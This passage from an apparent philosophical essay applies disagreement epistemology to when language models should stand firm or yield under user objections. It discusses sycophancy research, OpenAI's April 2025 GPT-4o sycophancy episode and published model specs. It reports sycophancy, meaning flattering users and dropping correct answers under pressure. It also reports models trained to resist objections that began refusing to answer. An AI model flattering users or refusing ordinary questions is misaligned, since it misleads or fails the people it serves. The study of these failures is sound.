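Domingos Faria's *Gnostic Disagreement Norms* applies this distinction to disagreement. His evaluative norm is that standing firm is a good attitude if and only if one knows the disputed claim. His prescriptive norm is that one must stand firm if and only if one's belief comes from good dispositions, which tend to produce knowledge in normal cases. Otherwise, one should move towards the other party if their dispositions are better, and suspend judgement if the two parties' dispositions are equally bad.

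Faria compares the two norms to the claims that a good school is safe and that its board ought to hire safety monitors. The board may hire monitors who turn out to be careless, or hire none and have a safe school because the teachers keep watch. In the same way, someone can satisfy either norm for disagreement and violate the other. In Faria's example, which resembles Kelly's rejected proof, a mathematician who ignores her mistaken colleagues may still know the theorem, so her attitude is good. But she ought not to ignore them, because people who dismiss experts in such situations are usually wrong. Faria agrees with Lackey that people may dismiss a denial that 2 + 2 = 4, but not someone else's different figure for a restaurant bill.

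He also borrows Williamson's example of an examinee who thinks he is guessing the answers to history questions but learned them in lessons he has forgotten. On Williamson's view, the examinee knows the answers. The model's date for Waterloo is similar, since it comes from documents that the model can't consult. Under the evaluative norm, it would be good for the model to keep the date even if it believed it was guessing. Under the prescriptive norm, whether it ought to keep the date would depend on how well the disposition behind that response performs in other cases.

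Faria admits that people can't always tell whether their dispositions are good, but thinks advice such as "consider objections" is more useful than "believe only what you know". He excuses people who had no chance to develop better dispositions, such as a farmer whose community taught him to time his sowing by a ritual. Developers shape a model's dispositions through training, so the model has little more chance than the farmer to change them.

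### Whether dispositions add anything to reliability

The appeal to dispositions may seem to be no different from reliabilism. Siscoe (2021), in *No Work for a Theory of Epistemic Dispositions*, argues that dispositions solve none of the problems that led philosophers to abandon reliabilism for them. In one of his examples, a brain lesion makes a patient believe that they have a brain lesion. A doctor runs tests and mistakenly says that there is no lesion, but the patient can't stop believing that there is one. The lesion produces only true beliefs, yet the patient's belief seems unjustified. Siscoe considers four theories of dispositions and finds that, on each, the lesion gives the patient a disposition to believe the truth.

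Siscoe argues that dispositional accounts do no better than reliabilism with the generality problem or with the victims of a deceiving demon, whose beliefs seem justified although nearly all are false. Defenders have proposed further conditions, for instance that a disposition must be sensitive to counterevidence or accepted by the community. Siscoe replies that reliabilists can add any of these conditions that help, so the dispositions themselves contribute nothing to solving these problems.

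Two of Lasonen-Aarnio's remarks bear on this criticism, though neither is a reply to Siscoe. In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, she says that there is a fact about which dispositions a person manifests, which makes some progress with the generality problem. But she accepts that the problem returns when one asks which cases are relevant, and that the answer depends on the evaluator's interests. In the lesion example, the patient's disposition is bad if the relevant cases are all those in which patients dismiss their test results, but it never fails if they are only those in which the patient has this lesion. In a footnote to *Perspectives and Good Dispositions*, she also allows that methods or rules could play the role of dispositions if someone could explain which are feasible, though she doubts that anyone can.

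Siscoe seems right that little depends on the word "disposition". But he is criticizing the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a disposition to believe the truth, and Lasonen-Aarnio's later account adds a comparison with feasible alternatives. Reliabilists ask only whether a process is reliable enough. A model might pass that test if three quarters of the answers it defends are correct, even if a small change in training would raise that share to nine tenths. Reliabilists could adopt the comparison too, and it is useful for language models whatever one calls it, because developers can often train several versions and compare them.

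### Training a model to resist and to accept

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) compared models trained only on examples of resisting false claims, only on examples of accepting true ones, or on an equal mixture of both. To create the examples, they had two small models debate trivia questions, sometimes prompting a model to resist its opponent's claims and sometimes to accept them. At each turn they generated several alternative replies and scored each by how many correct answers it contained or led to later. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

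The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B. The first two columns give its accuracy before and after a user says "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The last two come from debates in which the other speaker argued for a wrong answer against a right one, or the reverse.

| Training | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after it | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
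| None of this kind | 73% | 40% | 55% | 62% |
| Accepting only | 65% | 56% | 42% | 66% |
| Resisting only | 44% | 43% | 51% | 14% |
| Both | 73% | 73% | 80% | 69% |

When the model was trained only to resist, its accuracy barely fell under the challenge, but it became worse at answering questions, partly because some versions learned to refuse to answer. On a test that measured only the drop in accuracy, this training would have scored nearly as well as the balanced kind.

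Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also asked what made a model switch answers. They used six features to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model with balanced training, would adopt the other speaker's answer. The predictions were right 96% of the time, and almost as often with only two features, the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. The balanced model therefore seems to compare how plausible the two answers are, which it can do without any beliefs about its own reliability. But this comparison requires an alternative answer, which a user who says only "that is wrong" doesn't supply.

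Later results are less encouraging. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their right answers on average. When they received a reference note supporting the true answer, they corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones. On a set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B to withstand pressure reduced its yielding by 33 percentage points, but also reduced its use of genuine evidence by about 50 points. Training models both to withstand pressure and to use evidence still failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why suppressing one tends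 to suppress the other.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Ma and colleagues set a stricter standard. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues emphasise overall accuracy, which balanced training improved in all three of their models. But in Mistral-7B, the training raised the share of right answers kept from 25% to 53% and lowered the share of wrong answers corrected from 66% to 59%, so it improved only one of the two.

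Models trained in the ordinary way seem to make little use of their uncertainty in disputes. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of small open models, from those trained only to predict text to finished assistants. Before any objection, they measured how far the probability of a model's answer exceeded that of a wrong alternative. When a user then proposed the alternative, most of the assistants gave up the answers with the largest gaps almost as often as those with the smallest. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistants were complying with disagreement rather than updating on evidence. The models trained only to predict text mostly kept their answers after an objection that named no alternative, so later training apparently added the tendency to give in.

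*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that interventions that make small models resist objections also make them correct themselves less when their replies are short, but that the two effects are no longer linked when the models can reason first. The paper adds that the value of applying interventions to only some answers is limited by how well a model can tell whether it is correct. Instructing a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable. In *SWAY* (2026), such an instruction made Llama agree with users even more, while it made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree with users more often.

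### A thousand disputed answers

This example illustrates how much a signal can improve a disposition. Suppose users dispute 1,000 of a model's answers, of which 700 are well founded and 300 are merely fluent. If 95% of the well-founded answers and 30% of the merely fluent ones are right, the model has given 665 + 90 = 755 right answers and 245 wrong ones. Suppose also that an internal signal flags 80% of the merely fluent answers and 10% of the well-founded ones, and that within each group it flags right and wrong answers at the same rate.

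If the model gives up every flagged answer, it keeps 630 well-founded answers and 60 merely fluent ones. About 617 of these 690 are right (630 × 0.95 + 60 × 0.3), or 89%. The model also gives up about 138 right answers. The table compares this with dispositions that don't use the signal. The scores follow Lasonen-Aarnio's method, with 1 point for each right answer kept, 0 for each answer given up, and a penalty of 2 or 4 points for each wrong answer kept.

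| What the model does | Answers kept | Right answers among them | Score with a penalty of 2 | Score with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 755 (75.5%) | 265 | −225 |
| Keeps 690 at random | 690 | 521 (75.5%) | 183 | −155 |
| Keeps the 690 unflagged answers | 690 | 617 (89%) | 470 | 323 |
| Gives up everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model doesn't make its remaining answers more accurate just by yielding to more objections. If it yields at random to 310 objections, about 75.5% of the answers it keeps are still right, and it gives up 234 right answers instead of 138. Without a signal of which answers are wrong, the best disposition is to keep every answer if the penalty for a wrong one is less than about three times the value of a right one, and to give up every answer if the penalty is larger.

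If the model has no signal that varies with how well founded its answers are, and the penalty is 2, the best feasible disposition makes it defend its invented treaty date. Oddly, Lasonen-Aarnio's account evaluates that response positively. If the penalty is 4, the best feasible disposition makes the model abandon its answer about Waterloo. Neither disposition does what a justificationist norm requires. For that, the model needs such a signal, even if it is only the subject of the question.

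With the signal, the model can come much closer to the norm, but it will still keep 60 merely fluent answers, and the treaty date might be one of them. Using the signal is better than keeping every answer as long as a wrong answer is at least 0.81 times as bad as a right one is good. That condition is always met if, as Lasonen-Aarnio assumes, the badness of false belief outweighs the goodness of true belief or knowledge.

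Suppose a weaker signal flagged 82% of the merely fluent answers and 30% of the well-founded ones, roughly the rates at which LLaMA declined questions after the training by Cheang and colleagues. The model would keep 544 answers, again about 89% of them right, but give up 273 right ones. For it to do better than a model that kept every answer, a wrong answer would have to do more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one did good.

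### Testing which disposition a model has

A model that keeps 690 of 1,000 disputed answers could have any of several dispositions. An experimenter could tell them apart by challenging the model's answers to the same questions in different ways. The experimenter would first sort the answers into well-founded and merely fluent ones without considering whether they are correct, for instance by searching the training text of a fully open model for documents that support them.

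The experimenter then challenges each answer in several separate conversations. If the answer is right, the user proposes a false one. If it is wrong, the user proposes the true answer in one conversation and another false answer in a second. The user makes each challenge once without reasons and once with them. The reasons for true and false answers need to be equally persuasive, or the model could succeed by judging the arguments alone. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) offers a way to do this by having a language model invent a justification, a citation and an abstract for the proposed answer, whether or not it is correct. Some conversations should also include genuine evidence, such as the reference notes that Ma and colleagues used, because a good disposition would respond to it.

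Finally, the experimenter repeats everything in a domain that the training on disputes didn't cover. If that training used historical dates, the new questions might be about the boiling points of chemicals. The set should again include both well-founded and merely fluent answers, since a model might otherwise do well by distrusting everything unfamiliar.

| Result | Disposition it suggests |
|---|---|
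| The model keeps well-founded and merely fluent answers equally often. | General firmness or general compliance |
| It gives way much more often when the user adds reasons, even invented ones. | Deference to anything that looks like an argument |
| It keeps well-founded answers more often, but only in the familiar domain. | A rule learned for that subject |
| It keeps well-founded answers more often in both domains, and gives way to genuine evidence. | Sensitivity to how well founded its answers are |

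The model could produce the last result by relying on either an internal signal or how famous the subject was. To tell which, the experimenter would also have to compare questions about equally famous subjects or alter the signal directly.

### Whether the disposition carries over

Training on one kind of dispute will help with others only if the disposition generalises. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They trained their models only on trivia, but balanced training also made Llama-3.1-70B less likely to adopt misinformation on four other sets of questions, cutting the average rate from 61% to 23%. The training also helped when two models discussed questions that need several steps of commonsense reasoning. Without it, the pair's final accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower when the stronger model spoke first, and with it the order made a difference of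 less than 1 point. However, all of these questions concerned general knowledge, so they were fairly similar to trivia.

Research on other kinds of trained behaviour gives reasons for caution. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested how older Claude models behaved in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on examples that closely resembled the test improved the models' scores on it, but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, almost eliminated its own misbehaviour on the test. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in an update on the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts.

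Neither source is about factual disputes, and the comparison may be misleading. A model that understands why it shouldn't deceive people may be able to apply that reason in a new situation, but to defend only well-founded answers, a model must also be able to identify them, and explaining the principle doesn't give it that ability. If the internal signal for boiling points differs from the one for dates, training could teach the principle perfectly and the model would still defend invented boiling points. But the finding about training on close copies of a test still seems relevant. A developer who trained a model on disputes about dates and tested it on more of them might conclude that it had become sensitive to the grounds for its answers when it had only learned how to handle dates.

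A disposition that doesn't generalise can still be good where it applies. Lasonen-Aarnio evaluates the dispositions someone manifests on a particular occasion, and doesn't require them to be part of a general virtue. An unkind person with a soft spot for someone can respond well to that person's needs. Similarly, a model may deserve a positive evaluation for giving up a treaty date it invented, even if it did so because of a signal that works only for dates. But this would be no reason to trust the model when it defends the boiling point of a solvent.

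## Placing the warrant in the developers' evidence

A user deciding whether to trust a model about boiling points would do well to ask whoever has tested it on that subject, often its developers. This suggests another way for a model to do without self-knowledge. Perhaps it may stand by its date for Waterloo because its developers know that its answers about famous battles are nearly always right, even if the model has no such information. Its warrant, meaning whatever entitles it to keep the answer after an objection, would then lie in other people's evidence.

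### The man with a thermometer in his head

In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), Keith Lehrer imagines a man called Mr Truetemp. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in his head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he never checks a thermometer. He now correctly believes that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer holds that he doesn't know this, because he has no idea that his thoughts about temperature are correct.

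The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Lehrer's example alongside BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman. Nobody knows that Norman's power is reliable, whereas Lehrer's surgeon knows what the device does and could explain it.

The surgeon's knowledge doesn't seem to help Truetemp. Suppose two men have identical implants, but one man's surgeon tested the device a thousand times and the other's never tested it. If a neighbour tells each man that it is only 95 degrees, it is hard to see why the first man would have more right to insist on 104. A reliabilist will say that both beliefs are justified, because both devices are accurate, and Lehrer will say that neither man knows the temperature. The tests make no difference to the men on either view, although they give everyone else a reason to rely on the first man.

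Kelly's example of two ordinary thermometers illustrates the same point. You and I each consult our own, and the two have been equally reliable in the past. Mine reads 68 degrees and yours reads 72. Kelly thinks that we should obviously both give up our beliefs about the temperature, and that it would be unreasonable for me to keep mine just because my thermometer supports it. Equal weight theorists use such cases to argue that people should treat their own opinions the same way. Kelly rejects that conclusion about people but accepts the verdict about thermometers, because the two readings are all the evidence we have.

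Now suppose the manufacturer has tested my thermometer and found it much more accurate than yours. I may keep most of my confidence if I have read the test certificate, but not if it is in a drawer at the factory, and the thermometer isn't entitled to anything in either case.

This makes it hard for the developers' evidence to help a model meet Kelly's norm, which lets people stand firm because of their first-order evidence, such as the documents about Waterloo. Test results are only a reason to trust an instrument. Someone who relies on them alone is treating the model as a thermometer, and Kelly agrees with the conciliationists about thermometers.

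### Warrant from other minds and from design

On Sanford Goldberg's view of testimony, other people's thinking might still be part of the model's justification. *Relying on Others* (2010) treats the speaker's thinking as part of the process that produces the hearer's belief, just as perception is part of the process that produces a memory. For Waterloo, that process would run from the historians who established the date, through the writers who repeated it, to the model's recall. The developers who tested the model on battles checked this process but played no part in it.

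Tests affect the process only if developers act on the results. A factory that throws away its inaccurate thermometers sells thermometers that are more reliable on average, without altering any of them. Developers do something similar when they train several versions of a model and release the most accurate one.

Alvin Plantinga's *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) uses "warrant" for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. A belief has warrant if it comes from faculties that are working properly, in the kind of environment they suit, according to a design plan that aims at truth and is good at reaching it. The believer doesn't need to know any of this. Plantinga had people in mind, and held that their design might come from God or from evolution. A language model has designers in a much more ordinary sense, so it may look like an ideal case for this account.

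The hard part is the requirement that the design aim at truth. Someone who is gravely ill may feel sure of recovering because such optimism helps people survive. Plantinga denies that this belief has warrant, even if the person's faculties are working as they should, because this part of the design aims at survival. A model's training has mixed aims too. Developers steer it with reward signals, which are scores for the model's responses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company chooses these signals by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its rules, and whether users like them. On Plantinga's account, a model's date for Waterloo could have warrant if the model keeps it because training rewarded correct answers. An answer it switches to because training rewarded pleasing people has no warrant, even though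 the model is working as trained.

Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence*, also explains epistemic norms by appeal to functions. She argues that failing to take up easily available evidence is a malfunction, like that of a biological trait that fails to take in the input it needs. Lungs that don't take in the air around them would be an example. If producing knowledge is one of a model's functions, then a model that ignored a reference page pasted in by the user would be malfunctioning, however many accuracy tests it had passed. Simion's account requires no access, but on that account the developers' evidence doesn't excuse the model from responding to the user's.

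### From the laboratory to the conversation

Developers can bring what they know into a dispute by training the model to respond accordingly, by giving the model its error rates, or by publishing those rates for users. These methods differ in who gains justified beliefs and in what those beliefs are about.

Suppose tests show that a model answers 99% of questions about famous battles correctly but only 35% of those about minor treaties, and its developers train it to stand firm about battles and give way about treaties. The developers are justified in believing that this policy will serve users better than firmness about everything. Their tests don't justify them in believing that the Battle of Waterloo took place on 18 June 1815, because they may never have considered that question. A reliabilist can say that the model's answer is justified, and Lasonen-Aarnio might approve of the disposition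 behind it. But the model lacks the developers' evidence, just as Truetemp would lack his surgeon's evidence if the surgeon had also made him stand firm about his temperature beliefs.

People sometimes stand firm for reasons that only others have. A museum receptionist may insist on the date of a painting because the curator told her it was certain. But she knows that the curator has reasons, and she can send a doubtful visitor to the curator to hear them. A model that training has made firm may not know that anyone tested it, and the developers who tested it have probably never looked into the treaty.

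The model is more like the receptionist if someone tells it the test results. An operator can put the model's error rates into the instructions it receives before a conversation, and the model then has the developers' evidence as testimony. It can reason that it has just dated a famous battle, that it gets nearly all such dates right, and that a bare objection is therefore weak evidence against this one, and it can offer the user this argument. This meets the internalists' demand for something within the model's perspective that supports 1815 but not 14 March 1834. Truetemp's position would improve in the same way if the surgeon explained the device to him.

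The model gains a justified belief that its answers of this kind are usually right, and so that this one probably is. It still can't consult the documents about Waterloo. Its original answer rests on recall, and the testimony supports only its decision to keep that answer. This may be enough to meet an access requirement, which can be met without the ability to produce the original grounds. It isn't enough for Kelly's norm if recognition means appreciating the force of the first-order evidence.

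The model must also have some reason to trust what the operator tells it. Many philosophers think people may believe what others tell them unless something seems wrong. On that view, the model could accept the error rates by default. Others think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable. On this view, the model would need evidence about its developers' competence and honesty, which is probably harder to get than evidence about battles.

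Telling a model its error rates is different from ordering it to be firm. The order "Do not back down about historical dates" gives the model no reason to think any of its dates is right. Such an order works like training, though it is much easier to change.

If the developers publish the error rates, users who read them become justified in trusting the model about Waterloo and doubting it about the treaty, much as someone who has read a thermometer's certificate knows when to trust its readings. The model gains no justification from this. Publication may give it a reason to take objections more seriously, because a user who knows that it gets 99% of famous battles right and still objects may well have checked the date. The published figures may also end up in the training text of later models, but they would describe an older system and so be poor evidence of the later models' own reliability.

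### What an average leaves open

Test results describe classes of answers, so applying them to a dispute, which is usually about a single answer, requires choosing a class for that answer. Calibrationism and reliabilism face the same problem. Even when everyone agrees on the class, an average leaves out information that matters when a user objects.

Suppose two models each get 97% of easy questions right. The first always fails the same 3% of questions, while the second has a 3% chance of failing on any question. If a tester asks each question four times, the first model will be right all four times on 97% of the questions, and the second on only 89%. The second model could catch most of its mistakes by answering again, but the first would repeat them.

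In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much the scores of current models fall when the models must answer consistently. (This is Oran Kelly, not the philosopher Thomas Kelly.) They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to succeed across both repeated tries and close variants, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. With several tries allowed, however, all five could succeed on every group, so their failures were mostly lapses on questions they were able to answer.

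Oran Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This left out the easiest material, so the 85.8% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. Visual perception, which has little to do with remembering dates, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Each task was a single exchange, so no user objected to an answer. The gap between the two scores is still relevant, because an objection in effect asks the model to answer again. A developer who knows only that single answers are right 97% of the time doesn't know how often the model would give the right answer twice.

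Developers may also test a model on a different mix of questions than users ask. Suppose a model gets 99% of famous dates and 29% of obscure dates right. If 90% of the test questions are about famous dates, it will score 92% on the test. If only 50% of users' questions are about famous dates, its accuracy in use will be 64%.

Disputed answers are an even worse sample, because users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose they object to 2% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Only 37% of the disputed answers would be right with the developers' mixture of questions, and only 8% with the users' mixture. The developers can therefore learn very little from a score of 92% about when the model should stand firm. They would have to measure its accuracy on the answers that users dispute.

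### The update of April 2025

Developers can also test the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. By OpenAI's account, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

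The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. The model generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch tests tracked it. The company went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Two days after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous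 version.

The proposal has to take seriously why the trial with users was a poor safeguard. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well on a test that measures approval. A company also profits when people enjoy its product, so it has an interest in treating their enjoyment as a sign of quality. Here that interest favoured a model that was too agreeable, but a company that advertised its model's accuracy could have a similar interest in firmness.

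The episode also shows that the appeal to design is ambiguous. OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, but its training unintentionally rewarded it. The model was malfunctioning if its design plan is what the developers intended, but working properly if the plan is what the training rewarded. Plantinga's account gives grounds to criticise the model's flattery either way, since a design aimed at approval isn't aimed at truth. But it gives developers no assurance that they built the model they designed.

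One might reply that OpenAI had no evidence of a problem, so what it knew still supported the model. Simion discusses Goldberg's view that people can be at fault for lacking evidence they *should* have had, given what others expect of them. Simion objects that this relies too heavily on social norms, which may be bad. If no company had tested for sycophancy before a launch, nobody would have expected OpenAI to do so. Simion's own view requires people to take up evidence that is easily available, whatever the custom. The testers' doubts seem to qualify, although OpenAI did consider them and gave them too little weight.

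This episode shows how quickly a model can change after developers have tested it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name, and then altered the model's behaviour overnight just by changing its instructions. An accuracy figure for "GPT-4o" from March might not have applied to the model that users were arguing with in late April. OpenAI's account is about flattery and emotional support, however, so it doesn't show that the updated model abandoned more correct dates.

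### Published rules about standing firm

Several developers publish rules for how their models should behave, including when users disagree with them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty" among the rules in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Under the rule against sycophancy, the model should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. This excludes one bad reason for giving way but doesn't specify what a good reason would be. A model could follow the rule and still abandon its answer about the date of Waterloo if it took a user's "that is wrong" as evidence.

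The two rules also had limited authority. Users could explicitly set aside the rule against sycophancy, and the rule about uncertainty was only a default that context could override.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. This version rests on five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in outlook to the old one, with the same ranking of rules.

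Mowshowitz also reads it as telling the model to warn people who are making a mistake but let them make it. The model can do this and still stand firm about facts. If a user insists on a timeline that puts Waterloo in 1816, the model can write it while maintaining that the battle took place in 1815.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz lists calibration among the traits that make up honesty in that document. Being calibrated includes conveying neither more nor less confidence than Claude has. This rule seems to presuppose some access to that confidence, since a model can follow it deliberately only if the confidence it states can track its internal confidence. In many models, the two are only weakly related.

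Both documents set out aims, so evidence that models achieve them has to come from elsewhere. OpenAI concedes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and promises to be open about the differences, for example in its models' system cards. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow its rules.

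A good score on such tests would show that a model follows the rules, but not that the answers it keeps are correct. A model could keep its answers under any flattery or bullying and still be wrong about treaties, for example. To show that its firmness is justified, developers would have to report, separately for different kinds of question, how often the answers it keeps after an objection are correct.

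### Testing by outsiders

Outside testers have less reason than a model's developer to want a good result. Google wrote the questions for Humanity's First Exam and tested its own models on them, so the exam is an outside test for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it also covers, but not for Google. Google has released only about a fifth of the questions, which makes it harder for other developers to train their models on the answers.

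Outsiders' independence from the developer is different from the independence that conciliationists require. A developer's own test can already satisfy the conciliationists' principle, but testing by outsiders gives a better reason to believe the score.

Outsiders can't easily get a fair sample of questions for testing a model. The most useful test would draw its questions from real disputes, but only the companies that run the models have those conversations, and a company could choose a flattering sample. The test would also compare the model's answers with reliable sources and put each question to the model more than once. Testers would need to repeat it after every update and every important change to the instructions.

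The results would also have to reach the model. If an operator included an outsider's figures in the instructions, the model would have testimony from someone with little stake in its answers. If the figure for minor treaties were 35%, the model would have good reason to give up 14 March 1834. But it would have the same reason to give up a minor treaty's date that its training text recorded accurately. To keep that date, it would also need to know how strong its internal signal was this time, which no earlier test could show.
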